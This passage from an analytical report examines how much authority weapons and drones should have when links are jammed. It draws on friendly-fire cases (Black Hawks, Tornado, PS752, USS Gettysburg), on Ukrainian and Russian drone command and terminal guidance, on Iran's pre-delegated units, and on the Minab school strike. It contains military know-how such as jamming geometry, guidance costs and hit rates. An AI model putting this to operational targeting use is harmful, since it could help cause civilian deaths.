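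Supporters of stricter limits reply, with good reason, that jamming rarely affects the link alone. The same enemy may be falsifying navigation signals, setting out decoys and making smoke. The drone would then have to make the hardest decisions with the worst evidence, when nobody could correct it. An enemy could also choose when to trigger any wider permission, perhaps while the drone was over a town where a mistake would kill civilians and embarrass its owners. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects more broadly to autonomous weapons and calls the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Its criticism does not depend on jamming, but a broken link makes several of those risks worse.

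Oktenli accepts that an enemy will jam to protect itself, but denies that this justifies leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged. In his view, attacking on degraded evidence does nothing to defeat the jamming. He would remove only the permissions whose evidence has failed, so a drone could keep navigating, tracking or relaying data. He would also let it attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, and require outside confirmation before it attacked others. Independence matters because two cameras looking at the same inflatable decoy may make the same mistake.

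An enemy gains little by jamming a drone sent to attack a bridge or a bunker, since the drone can still attack under an approval that a person gave before the link failed. The enemy gains a lot if the target is a launcher that moves every few minutes, because the approval soon goes out of date. The case for more autonomy is therefore strongest for mobile targets, but these are also the most likely to be beside a school or in civilian traffic.

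Improving the link can be safer than building a drone that doesn't need it. With the spread-spectrum link in the earlier example, a jammer of equal power protects only the area within about 4 kilometres of itself when the controller is 40 kilometres from the drone. Moving the controller to 20 kilometres from the drone cuts that radius to 2 kilometres. An air force can also attack the jammer, whose transmissions help to reveal its position. A brief search for one known jammer, in an area with few similar transmitters, leaves much less for software to decide than a search for every military vehicle nearby.

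These measures cost money, put controllers at greater risk and will not always work. When they fail, the commander should accept losing some mobile targets where civilians may be present. She can reasonably allow the drone more freedom over an empty stretch of sea, where it has little else to hit during a ten-minute search for a particular warship. She has to decide this before take-off and treat it as a decision to launch a weapon that nobody can recall, and enemy jamming should not change what the drone is permitted to do.

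Defence against incoming missiles should be treated separately because holding fire can kill people within seconds. If a CCA is escorting a tanker and the CCA's link fails as a missile approaches, the commander may want it to intercept the missile without further approval. Few civilian objects look like missiles, and the commander can limit the permission to objects that will reach the tanker within a minute. The permission should not cover the aircraft that fired the missile, which could be harder to identify and may already have turned away.

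## How have delegated decisions to fire gone wrong?

Crews watching for incoming missiles have shot down a British jet, an airliner and an American fighter, apparently after mistaking them for missiles. American fighter pilots have also shot down two US Army helicopters while a radar aircraft was managing the airspace. In all four cases, the person who fired was close to the event, and someone else had information or authority that might have prevented the shot.

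### Two helicopters over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying coalition officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser over northern Iraq, where a coalition was enforcing a no-fly zone. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation by the auditors of the US Congress, gives the sequence of events:

1. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft over Turkey knew that the Black Hawks had flown into the zone.
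2. Two F-15s arrived to search the zone for hostile aircraft. Their pilots did not know about the helicopters.
3. The pilots found two radar contacts, failed to identify them electronically, and reported them to the AWACS twice. Nobody told them that friendly helicopters were in the area.
4. Each pilot made one pass to look at the helicopters, at a speed, height and distance that made it unlikely he would see their markings. The lead pilot took them for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman had not been able to tell, but did not say so when asked.
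5. The lead pilot shot down one helicopter and told his wingman to shoot down the other. All 26 people aboard died.

The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters, but he had less information than the AWACS crew. The radio link between them worked, so a single call from the AWACS crew could have corrected him. The helicopter crews were on a different frequency and could not hear the exchange.

The Airborne Command Element, which represented the air commander aboard the AWACS, also had the authority to order fighters not to engage. The pilots were supposed to report unknown aircraft to it but did not. The Air Force's investigators thought the element already knew about the interception, and they cited the air commander's testimony that the element had no power to make such decisions. GAO found that this testimony was wrong. If the commander believed what he said, his subordinates were probably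 unclear about who should intervene.

The electronic failure remains unexplained. The head of the Air Force investigation blamed it on the helicopters using the wrong identification code. A later Air Force analysis found that, with the settings the pilots described, some of their electronic challenges should have received a reply whatever the code. The pilots had time to check further. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that there was no reason to hurry.

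### A Tornado over Kuwait, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, the computer of a US Patriot missile battery displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic challenge and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

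The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The most important mistake came earlier, when somebody decided what the computer should count as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria covered many types of missile from around the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

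The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also could not see the wider air picture, and seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Headquarters might have stopped the shot, but the crew didn't need its permission to defend themselves, and they had little time to consult it through another battery in the minute available.

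Patriot crews were less likely to question the display because their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not concentrate on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The Tornado's identification system had also failed, most likely because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. The battery could use only one of the two identification modes it needed, because nobody had loaded the codes for the other. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they may have made no difference if the power failure had disabled both modes on the aircraft.

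A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the same war, killing its pilot, Nathan White. He was returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, according to The Register (2004). The British inquiry covered only the Tornado, so it did not establish why the Patriot shot down White's aircraft.

### Flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were on high alert. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* examines Iran's account of what happened, in Tehran time:

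- **About midnight:** The missile unit arrives west of Tehran.
- **04:54:** The crew moves the unit 100 metres and leaves its direction system misaligned by 105 degrees.
- **06:07:** The crew switches the unit from standby to operation.
- **06:12:** The airliner takes off from Tehran's international airport.
- **Minutes later:** The operator sees a threat, gets no answer from his command and fires two missiles, about 30 seconds apart.

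The misalignment would have made an aircraft to the south-east, at a bearing of 135 degrees, appear at 240 degrees, roughly the direction of Iraq. An Iranian general said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. But the misalignment should not have changed the speed or climb the radar measured, so the operator may have had other evidence that it was an airliner.

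The operator had no authority to fire. Iranian officials said they had never delegated it to his level, and according to an Iranian report cited by OPSGROUP, which advises airlines on risks to flights, an operator who could not reach the Coordination Centre was not allowed to shoot. Strictly speaking, then, this was a failure to keep authority at a higher level. The equipment evidently let the operator fire without permission.

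It is unclear whether the link failed. According to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), the operator notified his command, which never responded. This suggests that somebody failed to answer, but OPSGROUP's account of the same report is that the crew could not get through, which suggests that the connection failed. The Canadian investigators found no evidence of jamming. If there was an outage at all, they thought it was more likely caused by too much traffic or an overloaded command staff, and they noted that a network failure should have affected other missile units too.

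The unit's command probably had earlier chances to prevent the attack. Four other flights left the airport between 04:54 and PS752's departure. If the unit was tracking them, they would also have appeared in the wrong place, and the command should have noticed. Iran's claim that the unit was on standby until 06:07 would explain why nobody did, but the Canadians found it hard to believe that the unit would have been on standby during such a high alert. Iran could also have closed the airspace around Tehran.

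The evidence is weaker here than for the Tornado. Iran's accident investigators treated the military's actions as outside their remit, and Iran did not give Canada access to the unit's recorders. Canada's report is not neutral, because Canada was also seeking accountability from Iran, but it carefully separates its findings from Iran's claims.

### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* after an attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the ship had mistaken a jet for an incoming missile. One jet was lost and another narrowly escaped, but nobody was seriously hurt. The Navy published a 152-page investigation, which Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes as showing a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

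The commanding officer of USS Gettysburg decided to fire, and investigators blamed him most. But Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also criticised people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs or keeping quiet about them, and for relying too much on the ship's technology. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes how the identification systems and secure data links repeatedly failed.

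The voice link worked well enough to carry a warning. The jet's crew saw the launch and at first thought the ship was firing at a drone. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that somebody then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. An order might have come too late to save the first jet, but he could have stopped further shots without being certain there had been a mistake.

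The Navy, quoted by Janes, attributed the loss to too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, meaning people who speak up firmly when they think a superior is wrong. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), officials called the loss preventable even though the ships were under constant threat from missiles and drones.

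A newer case, from the 2026 Iran war, is less useful because its cause is uncertain. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected safely. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, but CENTCOM would not comment during its investigation. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports that three Iranian pilots, who had an obvious reason to take credit, later claimed on state television that their raid had caused the confusion. These accounts make it likely that the Kuwaitis mistook the F-15Es for Iranian aircraft, but they don't establish who gave permission to fire or what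 that person saw.

### Comparing the causes

| Cause | Black Hawks | Tornado | PS752 | *Gettysburg* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identification | Taken for Iraqi helicopters | Taken for an anti-radiation missile | Taken for a cruise missile, by Iran's account | Taken for an incoming missile |
| False or incomplete picture | The pilots lacked information that the AWACS crew had | The battery lacked the wider air picture | The display was probably misaligned, and command sent no correction | The ship's information was wrong, and equipment had failed |
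| Unclear responsibility | Yes, over who should warn the pilots or stop them | Little sign of it in the firing decision | The firing rule was clear, but the operator broke it | The commanding officer decided, but others did not challenge him or order a halt |
| Time pressure | Little | About one minute | Ten seconds, by an Iranian general's account | Constant threat, but no clear figure for the decision |
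| Misplaced trust in a display | No, the pilots relied on what they saw | Yes, and training encouraged it | Probable, but unproven | Yes, according to investigators |

All four cases involved a wrong identification, but so does every attack on the wrong aircraft, so this does little to explain why the mistakes happened. The other causes vary. More time to decide would probably have saved the Tornado, but the F-15 pilots had time and did not use it. A requirement to look at the target would have done little to help a missile crew at night, and it did not save the Black Hawks.

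In three of the cases, a second missile followed the first. The Canadian investigators note that the operator near Tehran fired again after seeing that his first missile had not destroyed the target. He had apparently not checked whether the target was hostile. For an uncrewed aircraft, it would be safer to limit each permission to one missile and require another look at the target before a second, at least when the target poses no immediate danger.

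### How a shared picture spreads a mistake

The shared picture that Galey recommends can save friendly aircraft, but if somebody wrongly labels a contact hostile, everyone gets the same wrong answer.

Suppose a friendly jet approaches a ship, a missile battery and three armed CCAs, each of which may attack hostile aircraft without asking permission. If each identifies the jet independently, with a 2% chance of mistaking it for hostile, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 10%. If all five rely on one shared label that is wrong 2% of the time, the chance falls to 2%. The shared label makes a mistake less likely, but when it is wrong, all five may attack, with no conflicting identification to prompt a check.

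The commander could require two units to agree before anyone fires. With five independent identifications, the chance that two or more are wrong is about 0.4%. With the shared label it stays at 2%, because the second unit is repeating what the first one told it. If the battery sends the label back as its own report, the ship's crew may take it for confirmation. A failed transponder on the jet could still mislead separate sensors.

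A central commander who saw the same false label could make the same mistake, but because only one person would be approving attacks, anyone who spotted the error would know whom to call. When five units can act alone, the correction has to reach all of them before they fire. If jamming cuts the links just after the false label arrives, the correction may never get through.

The clearest example of this in the four cases involved only two people. The lead F-15 pilot identified the helicopters as Hinds, and his wingman, who could not identify them himself, fired because of that identification. The Tornado and PS752 cases mostly support sharing more information, which would probably have exposed both mistakes. A misaligned radar can put a false track on everyone's screen, but other radars will show the same aircraft somewhere else, and software can flag the difference.

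Air forces should therefore share the air picture but label each identification with its source. A crew can then tell whether a second identification is independent or repeats the first and, if there is time, check with a different source before firing.

### Can these cases predict what uncrewed aircraft will do?

People operated all the weapons in these cases, so some of the causes will not carry over to uncrewed aircraft. One official told GAO that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots might have contributed to the rush to shoot. Software has no such rivalry. A CCA can also wait when a Patriot crew might be afraid to, because nobody aboard will die if it waits too long. It loses this advantage when the CCA is protecting a crewed tanker.

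The Tornado case applies most closely to CCAs. A computer classified the target using criteria that people had set beforehand, and a crew with very little independent information had a minute to accept or reject the result. A pilot supervising several CCAs could easily be in the same position. PS752 is also relevant because a CCA with a misaligned sensor or a false position may report a target in the wrong place with high confidence. If the CCA is authorised to fire without human approval, there may be no one able to notice the error.

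But four accidents cannot show how often such failures happen. Investigators examined them because something had gone wrong, and the cases don't include a count of correct engagements. Four mistakes in 400 engagements would be a rate of 1%, while four in 40,000 would be 0.01%. The accidents also don't show how often a crew rejected a bad classification and saved an aircraft, or held fire and let a real attacker through. They give no basis for saying whether software would make more or fewer mistakes than people.

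Working backwards from an accident can also exaggerate the importance of a broken rule. The F-15 pilots should have reported the unknown helicopters to the command element, but a member of the investigating board told GAO that doing so "may not have been common practice". If other pilots regularly skipped the call without shooting anyone down, its absence cannot explain the accident by itself. Skipping the call removed one chance to stop the attack, which mattered that day because the other checks had also failed.

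### Would better sensors and software have helped?

Supporters of automation can reasonably argue that these crews needed better machines. In the Tornado case, narrower missile criteria or a working identification system would probably have prevented the shot. The Ministry of Defence reported that changes had already begun, including a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure and a check with a controller after take-off. Over Iraq, software could have matched the F-15s' radar contacts with the information the AWACS already had on the Black Hawks, and alerted both crews. Near Tehran, it could have compared the airliner's known departure with the misaligned track.

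These improvements carry risks. If Iraq had secretly acquired a new type of anti-radiation missile, a Patriot with narrower criteria might have failed to identify it. A lock that prevented the Iranian operator from firing without a code from his command would have saved the airliner, if Iran's account is right, but it could also leave a missile unit unable to fire when a real attack cut its communications. The lock would have been worth that risk beside an international airport that had stayed open.

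Some remedies needed no advanced software. After the Black Hawk accident, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily air tasking order, which gave fighter pilots information that the AWACS crew had failed to pass on. The *Gettysburg*'s crew could have trained more with the carrier's aircraft, and the battle watch captain had a working radio and could have used it to order a halt.

There is a strong case for better technology, mainly to improve identification, but it doesn't show that the machine should decide alone. The Patriot crew added little to the computer's judgement because they had no other view of the airspace and had learned to trust the screen. Practice with false alarms might have made them wait, and engineers could have programmed the computer to check the track again before allowing a launch. Either might have saved the Tornado, because its path was about to change.

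## What have the wars in Ukraine and Iran shown?

In Ukraine, the two armies launch thousands of drone attacks a day and have had years to work out who should decide on them. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested a less familiar arrangement, in which Iranian missile and drone units reportedly kept firing on instructions they had received before air strikes killed their leaders. Much of the evidence from both wars comes from participants, who have reasons to exaggerate successes and blame others for mistakes.

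### How Ukrainian crews get their targets

Ukrainian units share targets through Delta, a digital map and battle management system that grew out of a volunteer project. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, operators behind the front watch live video from small reconnaissance drones and mark Russian positions on a map that other units can see. ICDS, an Estonian think tank, describes a process in which the coordinates go to a command centre, which orders a combat unit to strike. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* describes one such centre, an assault regiment's bunker where duty officers type reports into laptops and one man with three headsets coordinates the units on the ground.

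Each crew also enters its drone type, route and mission in a Delta module called Mission Control, according to *Over 150,000 digital reports*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The module replaced paper forms in early 2026 and gives every headquarters, from company to General Staff, a summary of what the crews did. This makes it easier to trust crews with decisions because headquarters can check the results, but it also gives senior officers more opportunity to interfere.

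Jack Watling of RUSI, a London defence think tank, studied some of Ukraine's most successful units in 2025. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that their commanders divide an attack on a sector into about seven phases over five to ten days. They begin by destroying enemy reconnaissance drones and mapping supply routes. Crews then mine those routes with bomber drones, while pilots use first-person-view (FPV) drones, which they steer by live video from the aircraft, to hunt anyone who tries to use the routes. Crews next attack the defenders' positions. Shortly before the assault, they keep FPVs overhead, often without a target, to stop the defenders from moving.

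That last task is close to a mission-type order, because the crew knows the purpose and can choose what to hit if someone moves. The commander still decides when each phase begins and can halt the operation at any point. The table lists the decisions separately, as far as these accounts allow.

| Decision | Crew or local team | Higher command |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when to attack | Reports what it sees | Chooses the sector and starts or stops each phase |
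| Which kinds of target come first | Has little say | Sets them for each phase |
| Which particular target to hit | Chooses when hunting along a route | Chooses when it issues a strike order |
| When to jam | Adjusts its own equipment | Coordinates jamming, sometimes down to a platoon |
| Whether to break off an attack | Pilot, while the video lasts | Anyone who can reach the pilot in time |

Higher command has to coordinate jamming because Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones. During an assault, commanders therefore rely more on artillery and send their drones against targets further back. None of these accounts explains who has to approve a strike when civilians may be nearby.

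Some of the best-equipped drone crews answer to a different chain of command from the troops they support. Ukraine created five drone regiments and brigades to reinforce the troops at the front, then moved them to a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) notes that these units can support an army corps, but the corps commander, who is responsible for the ground beneath them, usually does not command them. This causes friction similar to the 1940 disagreement between Park and Leigh-Mallory over who could use whose squadrons.

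Bob Tollast of RUSI thinks Ukraine may now need more central direction. In the Financial Times article *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025), he said that small, semi-autonomous units were very effective while Russia had no advanced drone operation of its own. He thought Kyiv needed a clear, centralised battle plan against Rubicon, a highly organised Russian drone force that hunts Ukrainian pilots.

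### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine also influences its crews' choices with rewards. Under a government scheme, units submit video of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. The government sets the value of each kind of target, so it can steer many crews towards targeting enemy drone pilots, for example, without giving an order. Delta's data also supports rankings of units, including one for reconnaissance, which the 413th Regiment topped in March and April 2026 (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine ranks its drone units on how deep they see* (2026)).

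Points work much like the penalties in the earlier auction example, and they can go wrong in the same way. If a lorry earns more points than a radio antenna, a crew may attack the lorry on a day when the corps commander badly needs the antenna destroyed. A points scheme also gives units a reason to overstate their results. Ukrainian analysts cited by Watling estimate that drones destroy only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as public claims suggest, because the Russians recover and repair many damaged guns.

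Totals are also a poor guide to success rates. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives a daily count of more than 6,600 targets hit in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 6,700 a day. The two figures cannot be combined into a hit rate, because the ministry's count comes from a later year and includes hits by other weapons. Combining them would wrongly suggest that nearly every drone hit something.

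### Russia's sectors and quotas

Russia has copied much of Ukraine's method but plans more of it at higher levels of command. In summer 2025 its 2nd Combined Arms Army divided 32 kilometres of front into 18 sectors in two bands, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Crews in the nearer band attacked anything up to 5 kilometres beyond the Ukrainian front line. A second group attacked supply routes 5 to 10 kilometres beyond the line, with a daily allotment of 560 drones, 111 of them guided by fibre-optic cable. Rubicon detachments covered everything beyond that.

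The army's parent formation, the Center Group of Forces, then extended the scheme along its whole front and capped use at 4,000 FPVs a day. It had about 1,700 crews by the autumn, so the cap allowed each crew an average of only two or three drones a day. A quota like this influences what a crew attacks without anyone having to approve each attack, because a pilot with two drones will choose targets more carefully. Another Russian army, the 6th, also gave each band its own list of priority targets.

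Russian infantry get much closer supervision. Watling describes soldiers creeping towards Ukrainian positions in groups of two to five, each with a radio around his neck, while a command post follows them by drone and tells them where to go. This fits a 2022 RUSI finding, quoted in Forbes' *Working Fast And Accurately, Russian Drones And Missiles Are Finding And Destroying*, that Russian leaders dislike giving subordinates the context they need to exercise judgement.

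Ukrainian units facing the 6th Army considered its system effective, but the new methods did not bring Russia a breakthrough in 2025. The lack of a breakthrough is weak evidence against central control, because Watling blames much of Russia's poor performance on badly trained infantry and commanders who do little to support them.

### Cable, software and success rates

Jamming has pushed both armies towards two remedies. The first is a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind the drone and carries the pilot's orders and the video. Radio jamming cannot affect it, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Russia relies on cable more than Ukraine does. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

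The other remedy is terminal guidance, software that steers the drone at the end of its flight, after the pilot has picked a target. Trench Art reports that Ukraine began using it on a large scale in FPVs in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Unlike cable, which keeps a person in control throughout, terminal guidance leaves the drone to finish the attack if the link fails.

DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (October 2025) reports the most striking success rate. In preliminary data from one brigade, the hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with The Fourth Law's $70 guidance module. The article does not give the number of flights counted or specify whether they included drones that crashed on the way. Leaving out those drones would matter a lot, because if half are lost before the pilot can pick a target, an 80% hit rate among the rest is only 40% of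 those launched.

The Hornet is a Ukrainian drone that attacks convoys well behind the front. A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones put its success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. A Russian channel has little reason to exaggerate the Hornet's success, although it may want to alarm its own side into improving its defences. Russians may also miss drones that crash in empty fields, which would inflate the rate. The article does not explain how the channel reached its figure.

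Pilots have been less impressed. In August 2025 an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling that his pilots would never use "pixel lock", a common form of terminal guidance, while they still had video, because it greatly reduced their effectiveness against most targets. Pixel lock worked better on air defence systems, other drones and antennas, which have regular outlines. A pilot from another brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground.

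These accounts can all be accurate. The officer was comparing the software with a pilot who could see the target, but when jamming cuts the video, a drone without the software usually misses. The Fourth Law also claims that its module can follow a target through shadows and tree cover, which simple pixel lock cannot do.

The $70 module can be worth buying even if the 80% figure is too high. At a 20% hit rate, a $350 drone costs $1,750 per hit, so the module would pay for itself if it raised the rate above 24%. Cable, at $2,500 a spool, is much harder to afford. A rise in its price could therefore move an army from cable, which keeps the pilot in control, to the module, which does not, without anyone deciding that software should have more authority.

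### Has a drone chosen its own target?

None of these accounts documents a verified case in Ukraine of software selecting a target without a human choosing first. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard said that drones could track targets, help with navigation and guide themselves at the end of an attack, but were not fully independent. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the developers of the Tyuvik, a Russian attack drone, claim it strikes "autonomously", but operators determine the targets first.

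The closest case may be what Watling calls "powered bombs", cheap one-way drones that nobody pilots in flight. Some home in on their target's radio or radar emissions, as a Harpy does. Watling does not say whether crews locate a particular transmitter before launch, so it is unclear whether a person chooses the specific target or only the type of target.

Outsiders would find it hard to confirm a real case of software picking a target, because video of a drone hitting a lorry looks the same whether the pilot or the software picked the lorry. Proof would require the drone's record of when the target was selected and whether the link to the pilot was working, and armies rarely publish such records.

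### Shooting down drones

Interceptor drones, which Ukraine uses to destroy Russian attack drones cheaply, are a clearer example of a person choosing the target and software completing the attack. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes a model that has been made with such software since March 2026. The system highlights a target up to 2 kilometres away. The operator confirms it by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept", and the interceptor then steers itself. The operator keeps some control after pressing the button, and can still adjust the interceptor's thrust or detonate it early.

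The operator may have very little time to decide. Russia's newer jet-powered drones fly at 370 to more than 500 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop*, which is too fast for many interceptors. At 400 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 2 kilometres in 18 seconds. A quick decision is easier to accept in air defence than in an attack on the ground, because few civilian aircraft fly over wartime Ukraine. Even so, in July 2026 a volunteer air defence operator reportedly hit a Russian helicopter that was hunting drones (Conflict Intelligence Team, 2026).

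Dispersed teams with short-range weapons handle much of Ukraine's defence against drones. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) quotes a US Army officer who worked with Ukrainian forces as saying that lower-level units routinely take on tasks that higher headquarters once handled. Fighter aircraft are different because Ukraine has so few. They have destroyed more than 2,500 Russian drones, but Justin Bronk of RUSI warns that the flying hours are unsustainable and that fighters should concentrate on cruise missiles and other important threats. His argument resembles Coleman's that somebody with a view of the whole war has to ration scarce aircraft.

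Ukrainian fighter pilots are now allowed to leave a planned target to attack a more important one, such as a radar or missile launcher, without waiting for central approval, according to a New York Times report cited by Breaking Defense. This is the closest that combat aircraft in the Ukraine war have come to mission command, and it gives the authority to the pilot in the cockpit.

### Iranian units without orders

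Iran had prepared for the loss of its leaders long before 2026. In 2005 Mohammad Jafari, who later headed the Revolutionary Guards, introduced the "mosaic defence", which divides the Guards into 31 provincial commands. Each has its own intelligence staff and stocks of missiles and drones, and is authorised to act on instructions issued in advance, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank. Iran's deputy defence minister said that each senior figure had also named successors three ranks down.

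After the strikes on Iran's leadership began, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were following such instructions (The National, 2026). The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, reports that he also attributed strikes on Oman to a mistake by units that nobody could reach directly.

Iran very likely delegated authority in advance, because officials described the system and attacks continued, at a slower rate, as more leaders died. It is less certain that the units were cut off. Tollast told the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) in April that local commanders knew what to do without orders but still needed some command system. He suggested that missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers, and mentioned reports of a military fibre-optic network.

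The opening attacks also relied on decisions made before the war. A drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March, and soldiers there said they had seen US intelligence placing the site on an Iranian target list (CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*). A unit working through a list needs little judgement, so continued firing does not show that local commanders were choosing targets well.

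The strikes on Oman are the main evidence of an error, but Araghchi had good reason to call them a mistake, because Oman had been mediating between Iran and the United States. *Iran activates its Decentralised Mosaic Defence doctrine*, published by bne IntelliNews, cites analysts who speculated that a regional command had deliberately attacked Omani port facilities to disrupt energy markets. Both explanations involve pre-delegation, but in the second a local commander was making foreign policy. Alternatively, Tehran may have ordered the strikes and then denied it. Nobody outside Iran can tell which explanation is right without the units' instructions or records.

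If Araghchi's account is true, the instructions failed to protect Oman, which Iran had strong reasons not to attack. A written ban on striking Oman would have been easy to include, and units could have obeyed it without contacting anyone. Limits that depend on events, such as sparing a country only while it stays neutral, are harder to write down. Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) argues that even a weakened force remains dangerous when it acts on authority given in advance and has no supreme leader to set limits.

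Stopping such a force is harder than keeping it going, because a few commands that can still fire are enough to continue the campaign, while a ceasefire holds only if all of them stop. If each of the 31 commands independently has a 95% chance of receiving and believing an order to stop on the first day, the chance that all of them do is about 20%. At 99% each, it is about 73%. An enemy that destroys Iran's communications to weaken its attacks also makes it harder for Iran to end them.

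If units' authority to attack had an expiry date, like the one suggested earlier for a drone's approval to attack, isolated units would stop attacking without needing an order. But Iran designed the system so that killing its leaders would not stop the attacks, and with an expiry date an enemy would know how long it needed to keep units out of contact. A government that wants both deterrence and control could let units' authority to attack other countries expire but leave them the authority to defend its own territory.

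### The school in Minab

The worst known targeting error of the Iran war was a strike that a central headquarters had planned in a hurry. On 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a Drop Site News count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers.

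A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible for a strike on a school in Iran, although the government has not publicly accepted this. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) reported in March that officers at US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

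People had chances to correct the mistake. Walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that did not feed the main targeting database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's report that officials bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that planners used an image about seven years old that did not show the school. An image from early 2019 should have shown the walls, so either the planners' image was older than reported or somebody missed them.

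The role of AI is still disputed. Officials involved in the inquiry told reporters that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated information. Maven had also helped to cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The site was listed as a military facility before anyone entered it into Maven, so staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. Maven may have contributed by making people less likely to check, but the inquiry's full evidence is not public. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold the inquiry's report until after the US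 elections in November at the earliest.

Speed and staffing are easier to assess. Officials involved in the inquiry said the order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If only one file in 1,000 wrongly described a civilian building as military, a list that long would contain one such error on average. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site. Officials are unsure whether a review would have revealed the problem, but reviewers would have mapped the site's civilian surroundings.

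A guest commentary for RUSI on the earlier American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites argues that planning can "relocate" human judgement to a point where people can exercise it properly. This works for a uranium plant under a mountain, because its use won't change from one year to the next. At Minab, people also made the judgement in advance, but they relied on records that didn't show the building had become a school. This was the same failure described earlier for old approvals, but with evidence that was years out of date rather than an hour.

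### What carries over to large combat aircraft

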